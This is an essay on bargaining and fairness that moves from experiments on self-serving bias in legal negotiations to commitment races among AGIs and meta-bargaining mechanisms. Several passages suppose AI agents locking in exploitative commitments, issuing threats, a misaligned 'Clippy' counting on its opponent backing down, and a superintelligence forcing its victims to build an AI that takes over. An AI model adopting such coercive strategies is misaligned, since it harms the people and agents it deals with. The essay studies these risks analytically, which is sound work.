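People who have never heard of Nash disagree about fairness in similar ways. The casebook chapter *Perception, Fairness, Psychological Traps, and Emotions* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) reprints an article in which the legal scholar Nancy Welsh reduces the criteria people use to four: equal shares, shares according to need, shares in proportion to contribution, and a generosity rule under which nobody wants to come out ahead of the other. She imagines two business partners, one who has an idea and will do the work but has little money, and another who supplies the capital. Equality would split the income in half, and need would give more to the poorer partner. To divide it in proportion to contribution, they would first have to agree on what the idea is worth relative to the capital.

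The same chapter describes a quarrel over a baseball. In 2001 Alex Popov caught Barry Bonds's 73rd home run of the season in his glove but lost the ball in the scrum that followed, and Patrick Hayashi ended up with it. Popov argued that the ball belonged to the first person to possess it, while Hayashi argued that it belonged to the fan who ended up with it. Each offered the other less than $100,000 for a ball they both thought was worth over a million. After 18 months of litigation, a judge ordered them to sell it and split the proceeds. They got $225,000 each, which was less than either man's legal fees.

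Each man's principle gave him the whole ball. An older experiment shows, to a lesser degree, the same tendency to favor principles that benefit oneself. Messick and Sentis (1979) told subjects that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and asked what another should get for working ten. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that subjects who imagined having worked the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, close to the $35.71 that equal hourly pay would give. Those who imagined that the other person had worked the ten hours said $30.29, about halfway between that amount and the $25 that equal total pay would give.

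### The motorcycle case

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested whether this tendency makes negotiations fail. They used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One subject played the motorcyclist and another the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had too.

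Before bargaining, each subject wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the judge's award earned a dollar. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with each $10,000 in the case worth one real dollar. Every five minutes they submitted bids at the same time. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Otherwise, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. If a pair never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and each side had paid $25,000 in fees.

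If the motorcyclist and driver failed to settle, the motorcyclist kept $5,560 and the driver lost $55,560. At the outset, any settlement between those two figures was better for both than going to the judge. Each failed round cost them another $10,000 combined.

The researchers varied only when subjects learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the testimony, and others after they had read everything and written down both figures. Among the pairs who knew their roles first, 28 per cent failed to settle, against 6 per cent of the others. Autor (2006) notes in his lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers controlled for the gap between the two sides' perceptions. This fits their hypothesis that people find it easier to interpret evidence with a bias than to revise an unbiased estimate they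 have already made.

The size of the gap is clearest in a 1993 experiment, summarized in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019), which used the same case and gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students their roles at the start. On average, the motorcyclists' idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher than the drivers', a difference of more than half the judge's award. Their predictions of the award were $14,527 higher. Pairs whose figures were further apart took longer to settle and were more likely to reach no settlement. That alone can't show that the gap caused the failures, since stubborn people might both have slanted views and dislike compromise. The 1995 design dealt with this by randomizing the order in which subjects received information.

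Babcock and colleagues found that telling subjects about the bias changed neither the gap between the two sides' predictions of the award nor the rate of settlement. Subjects who had been warned expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Asking each side to list the weaknesses of its own case did reduce the gap and make settlement more likely. In their experiment with 98 business students, nine of 26 ordinary pairs failed to settle, compared with one of 23 pairs who had made such lists. The gap was $4,676 with the lists and $21,783 without them.

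### Replications and doubts

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner 2019) repeats the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis of the old and new data together gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful, because the direction was the same and because the way subjects weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role. Spamann's (2024) overview of this research cites the paper simply as a replication, but the drop from 28 to 6 per cent in the 1995 experiment probably overstates how much knowing one's role matters.

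Stark and Milyavsky had 468 law students judge the case without bargaining over it. They randomly assigned each student to represent one side and raised all the dollar amounts by half to allow for inflation. Earlier subjects had reported what a neutral third party would think fair, but these students reported what they themselves would consider fair, whatever the judge decided. The settlements the two sides considered fair differed by $16,134. Their predictions of the award differed by only $2,483, which could easily have been chance.

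Half of the students listed the weaknesses of their client's case. This removed the gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's ruling, but their views of a fair settlement were still $15,684 apart. A person can expect a judge to rule against him and still think he deserves more. Fairness standards may therefore be harder to reconcile than beliefs about facts. However, the students worked online without supervision, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone settled.

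Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Practising lawyers tend to predict outcomes that favour their own clients, but Spamann relays the objection that lawyers choose which side to work for, so those who believe in a cause may be the ones who take it up. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports a similar bias in contract negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides disagreed about which other districts' salaries were comparable to their own, and the bias was correlated with impasses. But Autor points out that the union and board representatives may have given the researchers strategic answers.

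Bargaining also breaks down for reasons unrelated to fairness standards. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave subjects an easy or a hard task to raise or lower their confidence before the subjects divided what they had jointly produced. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task. Two people who both accept payment by contribution can still fail to agree if each thinks he contributed more.

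### Honest differences and strategic choices

In the 100-unit example, A may favour Kalai–Smorodinsky for two different reasons. A may honestly disagree with B about fairness because A finds monotonicity more convincing than independence of irrelevant alternatives. A would then defend the same rule in B's position and accept 33.3 units. Or A may have chosen the standard strategically, by working out both answers and picking the rule that gives A more. A would then favour Nash in B's position.

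The researchers in the motorcycle case assigned roles at random, so the gap between the two sides must come from the role, and many of the subjects would have thought differently in the other role. Yet they don't seem to have been pretending, since they could earn money by predicting the award accurately and had nothing to gain by slanting their guess. In another experiment, which Stark and Milyavsky cite, a reward of 100 euros for predicting a court's ruling did not reduce the bias of students playing prosecutors and defence lawyers. People also choose standards strategically. Welsh, summarizing research on negotiators, writes that people with no relationship to the other side and no expectation of meeting again use whichever principle gives them the better result, while those who expect a good continuing relationship tend towards equal shares.

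Yudkowsky's scheme penalizes bargainers who hold a skewed standard by leaving them with less. This gives a bargainer who chose the standard for profit a reason to drop it, but one who sincerely believes in it, and doesn't know that self-interest shaped the belief, keeps it and is penalized each time. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* reaches a related result in a model of the Ultimatum game where some people understand their own bias and others don't. In that model, talks break down because of proposers who don't understand their bias.

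A responder can seldom tell whether the other party believes in its fairness standard or chose it for the payoff. If B insists on 50/50, it will cite the independence axiom in either case. Seeing B in the opposite role would help, because B would have trouble explaining its demand if it had previously accepted 33.3 units as the fair share for someone in its current position. Parties who meet only once, or always in the same roles, can't make this comparison.

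## The argument that the race moves up a level

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagined two AGIs that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and cannot get out of an all-out war.

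In the 100-unit example, B gets 50 units under Nash and 33.3 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, so A and B have reason to prefer different standards. If A has bound itself to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, A punishes B for taking more than 33.3 units and B punishes A for taking more than 50. Any deal that neither would punish wastes at least 16.7 units. If A had instead chosen Nash and B Kalai–Smorodinsky, A would be content with 50 units and B with 33.3, leaving 16.7 unclaimed.

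Kokotajlo's agents could both be sincere and have reached different conclusions. The objection to fairness-conditioned policies goes further. If the standard decides who gets what, an agent has a reason to choose a standard that favors it, and to choose before the other side does. The race over demands would then become a race over standards.

### Four premises

The argument needs four premises:

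1. A fairness-conditioned policy needs a fairness standard.
2. Several defensible standards exist, and they favour different parties.
3. Some counterparts will adapt to a standard that an agent has already locked in.
4. An agent can lock in its standard before it knows the other's.

An agent that expects to meet enough adaptable counterparts then gains by locking in the standard that suits it, and by doing so early.

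The limit F/d doesn't determine F, so the policy needs a fairness standard. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both defensible standards, and they favour different parties. Defenders of the policies can't easily deny that some proposers adapt, because graduated acceptance relies on their doing so. The same proposers would adapt to a greedier F.

A standard is also easier to commit to early than a demand. To demand an amount, an agent has to know how much is available, but it can commit to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution years before it knows whom it will meet or what they will divide.

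However, an agent that commits so early may not know which standard favours it. A gains from Kalai–Smorodinsky only because B runs out of uses for the units. An agent that expects to be in A's position half the time and B's the other half averages 50 units under either solution, as long as its counterparts accept that solution. It could instead commit to using whichever solution gives it more in each case. That rule is just as easy to write down, but anyone who can read it will see that it isn't a view about fairness.

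The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar move in 1984. He imagined two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One has a bomb, has made himself always carry out his threats, and threatens the other to force him to work. The victim can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since threatening him would then be pointless. Parfit added that this works only because the man with the bomb foolishly never threatened to disregard such a change, which would have been a commitment one level higher.

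### Recurring once, and recurring for ever

The four premises support only the claim that the race recurs once, over fairness standards. They don't support the further claims that it recurs at every level above that without end, or that it does as much harm at each level as a race over bare demands.

The race can go on forever only if the premises also hold for the rules by which agents choose among standards, for the rules by which they choose among those rules, and so on. It stops at any level where agents see only one sensible option, where no option favours either side, or where nobody can commit before discussing the options with the others. It may also stop because agents have limited time and can reason through only so many levels.

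Instead of moving up one level at a time, A could bind itself to reject every standard, and every procedure for choosing a standard, that gives it less than 66.7 units. But this is a demand for 66.7 units, and B can treat it as one.

How much the race costs depends on what happens when two standards clash.

### A game over standards

Suppose A has locked in a standard and B, who proposes, takes it as given. If A holds Kalai–Smorodinsky and uses graduated acceptance, B does best to claim 33.3, leaving A with 66.7. If A holds Nash, B claims 50, leaving A with 50. A therefore gains 16.7 units by choosing Kalai–Smorodinsky over Nash.

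Now suppose that B locks in a standard too. A coin decides who proposes, the proposer claims the share that its own standard gives it, and the responder uses graduated acceptance. This table shows the average payoffs, with A's first. (The game is an illustration, and it ignores the small margin by which responders stay under the limit.)

| | B locks in Nash | B locks in Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
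| A locks in Nash | 50, 50 | 58.3, 41.7 |
| A locks in Kalai–Smorodinsky | 41.7, 29.2 | 66.7, 33.3 |

The bottom left cell is the clash, where each side holds its favourite fairness standard. When A proposes, it claims 66.7. B thinks 50 is fair for A, so it accepts with probability 50/66.7, or 75 per cent, and A averages 50 while B averages 25. When B proposes, it claims 50. A thinks 33.3 is fair for B, so it accepts two times in three, and both average 33.3. Averaged over the two cases, A gets 41.7 and B gets 29.2.

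In the top right cell, each side holds the other's favourite standard, and neither ever objects. A claims only 50 when it proposes, and B claims only 33.3, so the average lies halfway between the two solutions.

A and B are in equilibrium when both hold Nash, because either one's payoff would fall from 50 to 41.7 by switching to Kalai–Smorodinsky. They are also in equilibrium when both hold Kalai–Smorodinsky, because switching to Nash would lower A's payoff from 66.7 to 58.3 and B's from 33.3 to 29.2. A prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky equilibrium, and B prefers the Nash equilibrium.

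The payoffs come in the same order as in Chicken. Each side does best if it insists on its favourite standard and the other gives way, less well if both give way, worse if it alone gives way, and worst if both insist. So whoever locks in a standard first and makes it known picks the equilibrium, like the driver who throws out the steering wheel.

Under strict refusal, both players get 0 in the clash, because B turns down every claim of 66.7 and A turns down every claim of 50. The other three cells and the two equilibria stay the same.

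### How many counterparts have to adapt

Whether A should risk holding its favourite standard, Kalai–Smorodinsky, depends on how many of the Bs it might meet will adapt. Suppose some have bound themselves to Nash and the rest adopt whatever standard A has locked in. If A holds Nash, it gets 50 from all of them. If it holds Kalai–Smorodinsky, it gets 66.7 from those that adapt and 41.7 from those that don't, so it does better on average if more than a third adapt. The next table gives the thresholds for both sides.

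| | Share of counterparts that must adapt, under graduated acceptance | Under strict refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A gambles on Kalai–Smorodinsky | More than 33% | More than 75% |
| B gambles on Nash | More than 20% | More than 67% |

Graduated acceptance therefore makes a clash less harmful, but it also makes a self-serving standard worth trying even when fewer counterparts will yield. A similar trade-off appears in a third equilibrium, where each side picks its standard at random. With graduated acceptance, A insists on its favourite two times in three and B half the time, so they clash in one meeting out of three and waste 9.7 units on average. With strict refusal, they insist much less often, clash once in 35 meetings and waste 2.9. This means that softening the penalty for a clash doesn't reduce waste in proportion, but it isn't an argument for strict refusal, because real agents may never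 settle into such an equilibrium and sincere ones wouldn't choose at random.

The waste from a clash also depends on how far apart the rival standards are. With graduated acceptance, a clash between standards that give A 66.7 and 50 units wastes 29.2 of the 100 units. If the standards were half as far apart, at 62.5 and 54.2, a clash would waste 15.8, and at a quarter of the distance it would waste 8.2. So if the options lie closer together at each higher level, clashes waste less as the race moves up, even if it never ends, but nothing guarantees that they do. Under strict refusal, the distance makes no difference because any gap between the standards wastes all 100 units.

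### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that commitment races occur only among agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who looks committed. He would respond to an unfair demand with graduated acceptance, which the other agent could not avoid by committing before he did. He expected the same reasoning to apply to other cases.

He in effect denies that sane counterparts adapt. In the game over standards, this removes the motive for choosing a standard strategically. If every B holds Nash and none will switch, A gets 41.7 by insisting on Kalai–Smorodinsky and 50 by dropping it. But his reply doesn't give the agents the same standard to begin with, so two agents who follow it sincerely, one holding Nash and the other Kalai–Smorodinsky, still waste 29.2 units.

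Yudkowsky had invented a decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents, each knowing the other is rational, must defect against each other in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. He also suggested being equally suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first in the Ultimatum game gets $9.

DiGiovanni, who works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, thinks this comparison is misleading. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the players usually agree on the outcome they want and lack only a way to reach it. They can get there by using programs that each cooperate if the other does. In bargaining, the players disagree about which efficient outcome to reach. He argues that becoming more capable helps agents solve problems posed by nature, but the bargaining problem comes from other agents, who also become more capable.

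### Soto's counterpart

The researcher Martín Soto pointed out that Yudkowsky's procedure appeals to people who assume that the other player will probably best-respond to them. He then described a player who assumes the same about them. This player checks which notion of fairness the other holds and punishes the other more the further that notion is from his own, so anyone who best-responds to him will adopt his notion.

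Suppose Ann and Bob are splitting 10 dollars. Ann thinks 5 each is fair, and Bob thinks he should have 7 and she 3. Bob accepts an even split only 59 per cent of the time. Ann averages 2.95 dollars by keeping her standard and gets 3 by adopting his, so if she best-responds, she adopts it. Bob can do this with the same graduated acceptance rule that Ann uses. He thinks 3 is fair for Ann, so when she wants 5, he accepts with probability just under 3/5.

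Yudkowsky rejected the idea that players choose how sophisticated to be and the most sophisticated one gets 9 dollars. He expected smart agents to play in a way that gives neither a reason to try to outsmart the other. He said that if an opponent is foolish enough to compete over levels of sophistication, one can refuse every offer under 9 dollars, and no level the opponent chooses will change that.

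Soto accepted that a superintelligence could follow such a policy, but asked why most would. He argued that never rewarding an opponent for being more sophisticated is itself a notion of fairness, only a more abstract one, and that agents that start from different beliefs may not share it. For example, a young superintelligence that believes most others are simulating it and adapting to what they find would expect to gain by being stubborn. Soto called this the fundamental trade-off, between shaping other agents' incentives, in case they adapt, and adapting to those agents, in case they don't.

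His objection states most clearly how the race could move up a level, because it applies the reasoning behind graduated acceptance to the choice of standard. It is weaker as a prediction, since Bob's threat works only if Ann adapts. If she doesn't, they each average 2.95, so he loses as much as she does. Soto said he would think coordination much more likely if he became convinced that agents don't get stuck in their initial beliefs.

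### DiGiovanni's symmetry argument

Under what DiGiovanni calls the "Fair Policy," an agent makes a fair demand and answers unfair ones with graduated acceptance. He argues that, even granting that all agents with a symmetric notion of fairness would coordinate on the same bargaining solution, the policy solves bargaining only if almost all capable agents adopt it or if counterparts choose their own policies in response to it.

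He thinks almost all agents would adopt it before they can communicate only if they reasoned in nearly the same way and each took its own choice to settle what the others would choose. He sees little reason to expect this. Agents may have to make high-stakes commitments before they are very capable. Two agents with the same decision theory can still model the problem differently and notice different evidence about others. A bargaining method also works only against particular counterparts, so AI systems with different histories may learn different methods.

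Alternatively, counterparts might adapt to the agent. DiGiovanni asks why the agent should be confident of this when it refuses to adapt to them. It refuses because it doesn't want to be exploited, and its counterparts can reason the same way.

The payoffs in the game over standards give each side a similar reason to be stubborn. When A has locked in Kalai–Smorodinsky, B loses only 4.2 units by holding on to Nash, and it gains 16.7 whenever its known firmness makes an opponent in A's role choose Nash. When B has locked in Nash, A loses 8.3 by holding out and gains 16.7 whenever its known firmness makes an opponent in B's role yield. If B has reason to stand firm for the sake of other cases, so does A, and they clash if both act on it.

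Someone replied to DiGiovanni that a bargainer might know the other's source code, or might have learned from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair splits. He agreed that both possibilities were important. But an agent could exploit the first by committing to a high demand and expecting the other to read its code and limit itself to a compatible demand. And if some agents have already committed to high demands, insisting on a fair share against everyone is also risky.

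He concedes that the situation is not perfectly symmetric. He expects aggressive demands to be unusual, because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands and evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric fairness. He claims only that nobody can be sure AI systems with unfamiliar values will weigh the risks this way, not that war will follow. The asymmetry he concedes helps only to the extent that agents mean the same thing by "fair". Both solutions in the 100-unit example satisfy the symmetry axiom but give different answers.

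DiGiovanni applied the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's proposal of accepting deals that are worse for both sides. He imagined a well-meaning AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy, which is confident that Friendly will back down and doesn't much mind a fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst kind of conflict can no longer happen, and may demand more. Clippy therefore opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if it had opted out. DiGiovanni suspected that Clippy's confidence would be a mistake but thought this needed a separate argument.

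### What updateless agents can fix

Some defenders of updateless agents argue that these agents don't need to race to commit, because they can always do what wiser versions of their past selves would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni grants that this would prevent one kind of mistake, since an agent that uses the Nash bargaining solution only because it had never considered another impartial solution could switch to a better one when it learns of it.

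That would help some sincere pairs like Kokotajlo's, if their commitments left room for such a change. It would not help an agent that holds to Nash because it gets more that way. Two updateless agents that each avoid acting on the other's demand, to keep their bargaining power, are back in a game of Chicken where neither can see the other's move. Each will insist on its demand if it expects the other to give in, and nothing ensures that they start with the same expectations.

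A commenter under Kokotajlo's post proposed ending the race by having both drivers in Chicken wear blindfolds. A blindfolded driver can't see whether the other has thrown out the steering wheel, so the other gains nothing by doing it. The commenter added a scanner that would beep if the other car had already swerved, which would restore the original game. Kokotajlo replied that the drivers would then race over equipment, because a driver with only a blindfold beats one who also has a scanner. If each driver expects the other to carry a scanner, both may leave theirs at home and crash.

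### The exchange between DiGiovanni and Samin

The dispute came up again in April 2026. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* recommended changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off without requiring agreement on what is fair. Mikhail Samin, who had written a guide to using graduated acceptance against threats in general, commented that he expected smart agents, meaning ones that follow logical decision theory, to solve the problem straightforwardly without the details of bargaining. Such an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside other agents' predictions of it.

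Samin holds that it needn't matter when the other side commits, because an agent can apply graduated acceptance to a threat whenever it arrives. He would do so even if the threatener can no longer change its mind, like Yudkowsky with his robot. His example is a stone with "Threat" written on it.

DiGiovanni replied that this argument leaves out the main problem, which is that Bob has to decide before he knows Ann's policy. Committing to threaten her would be irrational if he knew she had such a policy, but if he expected a different one, his commitment was a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

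Both are right about the cases they have in mind. Samin's policy discourages anyone who has seen it or can work it out from making unfair demands, and it limits the damage from everyone else. In the game over standards, A has less reason to gamble on Kalai–Smorodinsky if more agents of this kind exist and others know it. How often A still gambles depends on its beliefs when it commits, and Samin doesn't settle that. His policy also lets Ann choose her own notion of a fair split. He suggests several formal solutions or a person's intuitive feeling, so the policy works equally well with Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky.

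### Kokotajlo's middle position

Kokotajlo agreed with most of what Yudkowsky wrote. He defined "consequentialist" narrowly enough to exclude an agent that turns down 4 dollars to discourage unfair offers, and he had claimed only that consequentialists get caught in races. He expected any agent that deserved to be called rational to handle these cases gracefully.

Kokotajlo worried about the agents that people will actually build. He wrote that an expert asked today for an account of rationality will usually offer a theory on which agents best-respond to whatever they face. Developers might build an AGI that way on purpose, or it might pick up the idea from its surroundings at an early, less capable stage. Training may not remove best-responding, because it works well when no other agents are around and in many cases when they are. By the time such a system could change itself into something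 wiser, it might already have begun to race.

He was still fairly hopeful, partly because the incentive to make exploitative commitments depends on whom one expects to meet. It is very strong among best-responding agents, but among agents with defences against exploitation, aggressive commitments waste resources, lead to fights and may provoke the others to gang up on whoever made them. He thinks agents rarely start out as pure consequentialists unless someone builds them that way, and that any who understand commitment races will want to stop being consequentialists. In the terms of the table of thresholds, he expects few counterparts to adapt.

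He also sketched an agent that pursues good consequences but refuses any action that a built-in test classifies as letting others exploit it. The test would need a definition of exploitation, and different agents might again choose different ones. Kokotajlo raised a different concern, that an adversary might find actions that pass the test but ought to count as exploitation. The test might also be clumsy and make the agent miss good deals. He suggested that agents put off thinking in detail about what adversaries might commit to until they have better theories of bargaining.

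In reply to an objection from DiGiovanni, Kokotajlo distinguished being exploited from being hurt. Nobody can exploit a rock, and nobody profits from threatening an agent that never gives in, but a threatener that committed long ago may carry out its threat anyway. If enough such threateners exist, resisting exploitation might not be worth it. Kokotajlo suspected that several considerations favour fair and cooperative policies over aggressive ones, but he was far from confident that together they were strong enough to remove the problem.

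### Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He wrote that he had made little progress on the problem after thinking about it on and off since 2009, and that others who had worked on it seemed stuck at about the same point. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to resolve the basic structural issue either. He had meant to describe properties that a solution must have, which ruled out some naive proposals.

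Dai thought it equally plausible that no clean solution exists and that agents will try to win the races by being as clever as they can, or mix racing with trading. If so, it isn't enough to ensure that AI systems follow the right theory, because there may be no such theory.

He also doubted that people would be good teachers. Many give in even to empty threats, he wrote, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. An AGI that learns from humans or defers to them may inherit their weaknesses. Kokotajlo granted that AGIs that defer to humans would perform at roughly the human level, but said that society mostly functions anyway. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai answered that superintelligences might face fewer limits than human exploiters. A human exploiter has to keep victims alive and working and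 guard against revolt, while a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over.

### A solution that its writer came to doubt

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* disputed the premise that committing early is an advantage. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It argued that a powerful agent is under no real time pressure, because a commitment can't influence an agent that hasn't seen it. The agent can refuse to look at the other side, think for as long as it likes, commit, and only then look. If both sides do this, neither knows the other's commitment when it makes its own, and the remaining danger is that their demands are incompatible.

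To keep a small overlap between claims from turning into a disaster, the post proposes a penalty rule. Suppose each side claims 51 per cent of a pie and is willing to leave the other 49. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which it falls short of its own 51. Each penalty increases the other until both sides are left with 47 per cent, so an overlap of 2 points destroys 6 points of the pie. Without the extra half point, a side could claim 70 per cent at no risk to itself, since it would still get at least 49.

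Larger overlaps do much more damage under this rule. If each side claims t per cent, both end up with 200 − 3t per cent, as long as that is above zero. Claims of 55 per cent leave each side with 35, claims of 60 leave 20, and claims of two-thirds leave nothing. The writer conceded that bad guesses would destroy more of the pie but expected superintelligent agents to guess well. That is a lot to expect when the sides have a range of respectable standards to choose from, as they do in the 100-unit example.

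On 13 April the writer added a note giving the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. It depended on each agent being able to think about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other so accurately that the other's threats influenced it. On 16 April the writer reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent can improve its policy by adding an exception under which it yields to anyone who made an unbreakable ultimatum before realising that the agent would include the exception. The exception saves the agent from a damaging fight with such opponents and, by its own terms, rewards no one who acted in order to benefit from it. But if agents include it, an early ultimatum benefits anyone who makes it without knowing that it will.

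A commenter offered a different reason to expect fair outcomes. Refusing someone who has turned himself into a rock punishes his earlier decision to do so, even though the rock can no longer respond. If most rocks with ultimatums used to be unfair bargainers, others will come to suspect all such rocks and refuse them, and the tactic will stop working. The writer thought this might be the better account but was less certain than before that the races end fairly, and now claimed only that the penalty rule might stop a small overlap from escalating.

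## Bargaining over which bargaining solution to use

A and B may disagree about whether the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fair and still agree on a procedure for choosing between them. Economists call bargaining over the choice of solution "meta-bargaining". A meta-bargaining mechanism takes a bargaining problem and the solution each party names, and returns a deal. If both parties accept the mechanism, they may both have nothing to gain by committing to a standard early.

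The economist Eric van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, introduced the approach with a mechanism that works in rounds.

### Van Damme's procedure

1. Each party names a bargaining solution.
2. The parties apply both solutions to the problem. If the two solutions pick the same deal, the parties take it.
3. If not, each party's claim is what its own solution gives it. From then on, neither party may get more than it has claimed, so any deal that would exceed a claim drops out.
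4. The parties apply the same two solutions to the deals that remain, and so on.

In the 100-unit example, B has no use for more than 50 units. Suppose A names Kalai–Smorodinsky and B names Nash.

| Round | Most A can still get | Most B can still get | A's claim | B's claim | Excess over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 66.7 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 50 | 57.1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 57.1 | 50 | 53.3 | 50 | 3.3 |
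| 4 | 53.3 | 50 | 51.6 | 50 | 1.6 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the parties shares in proportion to the most each could get. A's first claim of 66.7 is the most A can get in the second round, so A's share there is 66.7/(66.7 + 50), or 57.1 per cent. That share is then the most A can get in the third round, and so on. If A's last claim is m, the next is 100 × m/(m + 50). A's tenth claim is 50.02, and the claims approach 50 without reaching it.

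B's claim stays the same in every round. Lowering A's ceiling removes deals that favour A, but the 50/50 deal is still available and still has the largest product of gains, so it remains the Nash solution. The process therefore converges to 50/50, which B wanted from the start.

### Why both parties would name the Nash solution

Van Damme lets the parties name only solutions that are efficient, symmetric, scale-invariant and risk-sensitive. Risk sensitivity requires that a party do no worse when its counterpart becomes more averse to gambling. The idea is that someone who fears a breakdown in the talks will concede more to avoid one. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions meet all four conditions. The equal-gain solution does not, because it is not scale-invariant.

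*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that, among the solutions that qualify, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. That is, if both parties name it, neither can do better by naming another solution, whatever they are dividing. This table shows what the procedure gives A and B for each pair of choices in the 100-unit example, with A's units first.

| | B names Nash | B names Kalai–Smorodinsky |
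|---|---|---|
| A names Nash | 50, 50 | 50, 33.3 |
| A names Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50, 50 | 66.7, 33.3 |

B gets 50 by naming Nash and 33.3 by naming Kalai–Smorodinsky, whatever A does, so B names Nash. A then gets 50 either way.

In general, any party can secure its Nash payoff by naming the Nash solution. Suppose B names it. If A names a solution that gives A more than Nash would, A's maximum payoff is lowered, but the Nash deal remains available. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the Nash solution still picks that deal, so B's claim stays the same while A's falls until the two are compatible. If A names a solution that gives A less than Nash would, the claims are compatible immediately and B again gets its claim.

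Now suppose both parties name another solution, and in some problem it picks a different deal from Nash's. The Nash deal is efficient, so the other deal gives at least one party less than Nash would. That party can secure more by switching to Nash, so both naming the other solution is not an equilibrium in that problem.

This removes the motive for racing in the game over standards, where A gained 16.7 units if it locked in Kalai–Smorodinsky first and B adapted. Here B's best reply to a locked-in Kalai–Smorodinsky is still Nash, and A ends up with 50.

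The argument needs A's claims to keep falling until they are compatible with B's, and whether they do depends on which rules A may name. If A could name the rule "everything to A", A would claim 100 and B would claim 50 in every round, and the ceilings would never remove a deal. The symmetry condition excludes this rule, so the theorem doesn't show how to deal with a party that has bound itself to a demand, which was the original problem. It covers parties who have already agreed to name only rules of a certain kind and to let those rules be applied to a shrinking set of deals.

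A can also object to the shrinking. It claimed 66.7 units because it stood to gain up to 100 and B only 50. The second round treats A as standing to gain only 66.7, solely because of A's own first claim, although A has as much work to run as before. Someone who sincerely believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could say that it applies to the real problem rather than a trimmed version, so A's claim should stay at 66.7. The ceilings change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but not the Nash solution, so A and B are not conceding on equal terms. In this example, the procedure leaves A with the least that any efficient rule could give it, because B can't use more than 50 units.

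### Mechanisms with other winners

In 1988 Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's mechanism so that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution wins instead. Chun's version could end in a deal that left both parties worse off than they needed to be. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (Naeve-Steinweg, 2002) repaired this and some other faults. Kalai–Smorodinsky was still the only solution that was best to name in van Damme's sense.

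Van Damme's own mechanism has the same fault, as Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed. In the top right cell of the table above, for example, A names Nash and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky, so each claims only what the other's preferred solution would give it, and 16.7 units go to nobody. Her modified mechanism avoids this waste and keeps van Damme's conclusions. Her earlier paper, *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997), proposed repaired versions of both mechanisms, along with another variant of Chun's mechanism in which only the equal-gain solution is an equilibrium in every problem.

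*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel 2002) drops van Damme's restrictions on which bargaining solutions the parties may name. Any number of parties can play, each can name any solution, and the result still supports Nash. This answers the complaint that van Damme fixed the outcome by choosing the list of candidates, though a party that prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky can still object to the game itself.

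Another of her designs, in *The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997), has the parties bargain step by step. No matter what the other names, each does best to name its own dictatorial solution, which gives it everything, instead of a fairness standard. The outcome is the discrete Raiffa solution, which moves from the disagreement point to an efficient deal by repeatedly going halfway between the two parties' best cases. In the 100-unit example, A's best case is 100 units for itself and none for B, and B's is 50 for itself and none for A. Halfway between them, A has 50 units and B has 25. Either could use the remaining 25, so the second step gives each of them 12.5 more, and the final split is 62.5/37.5.

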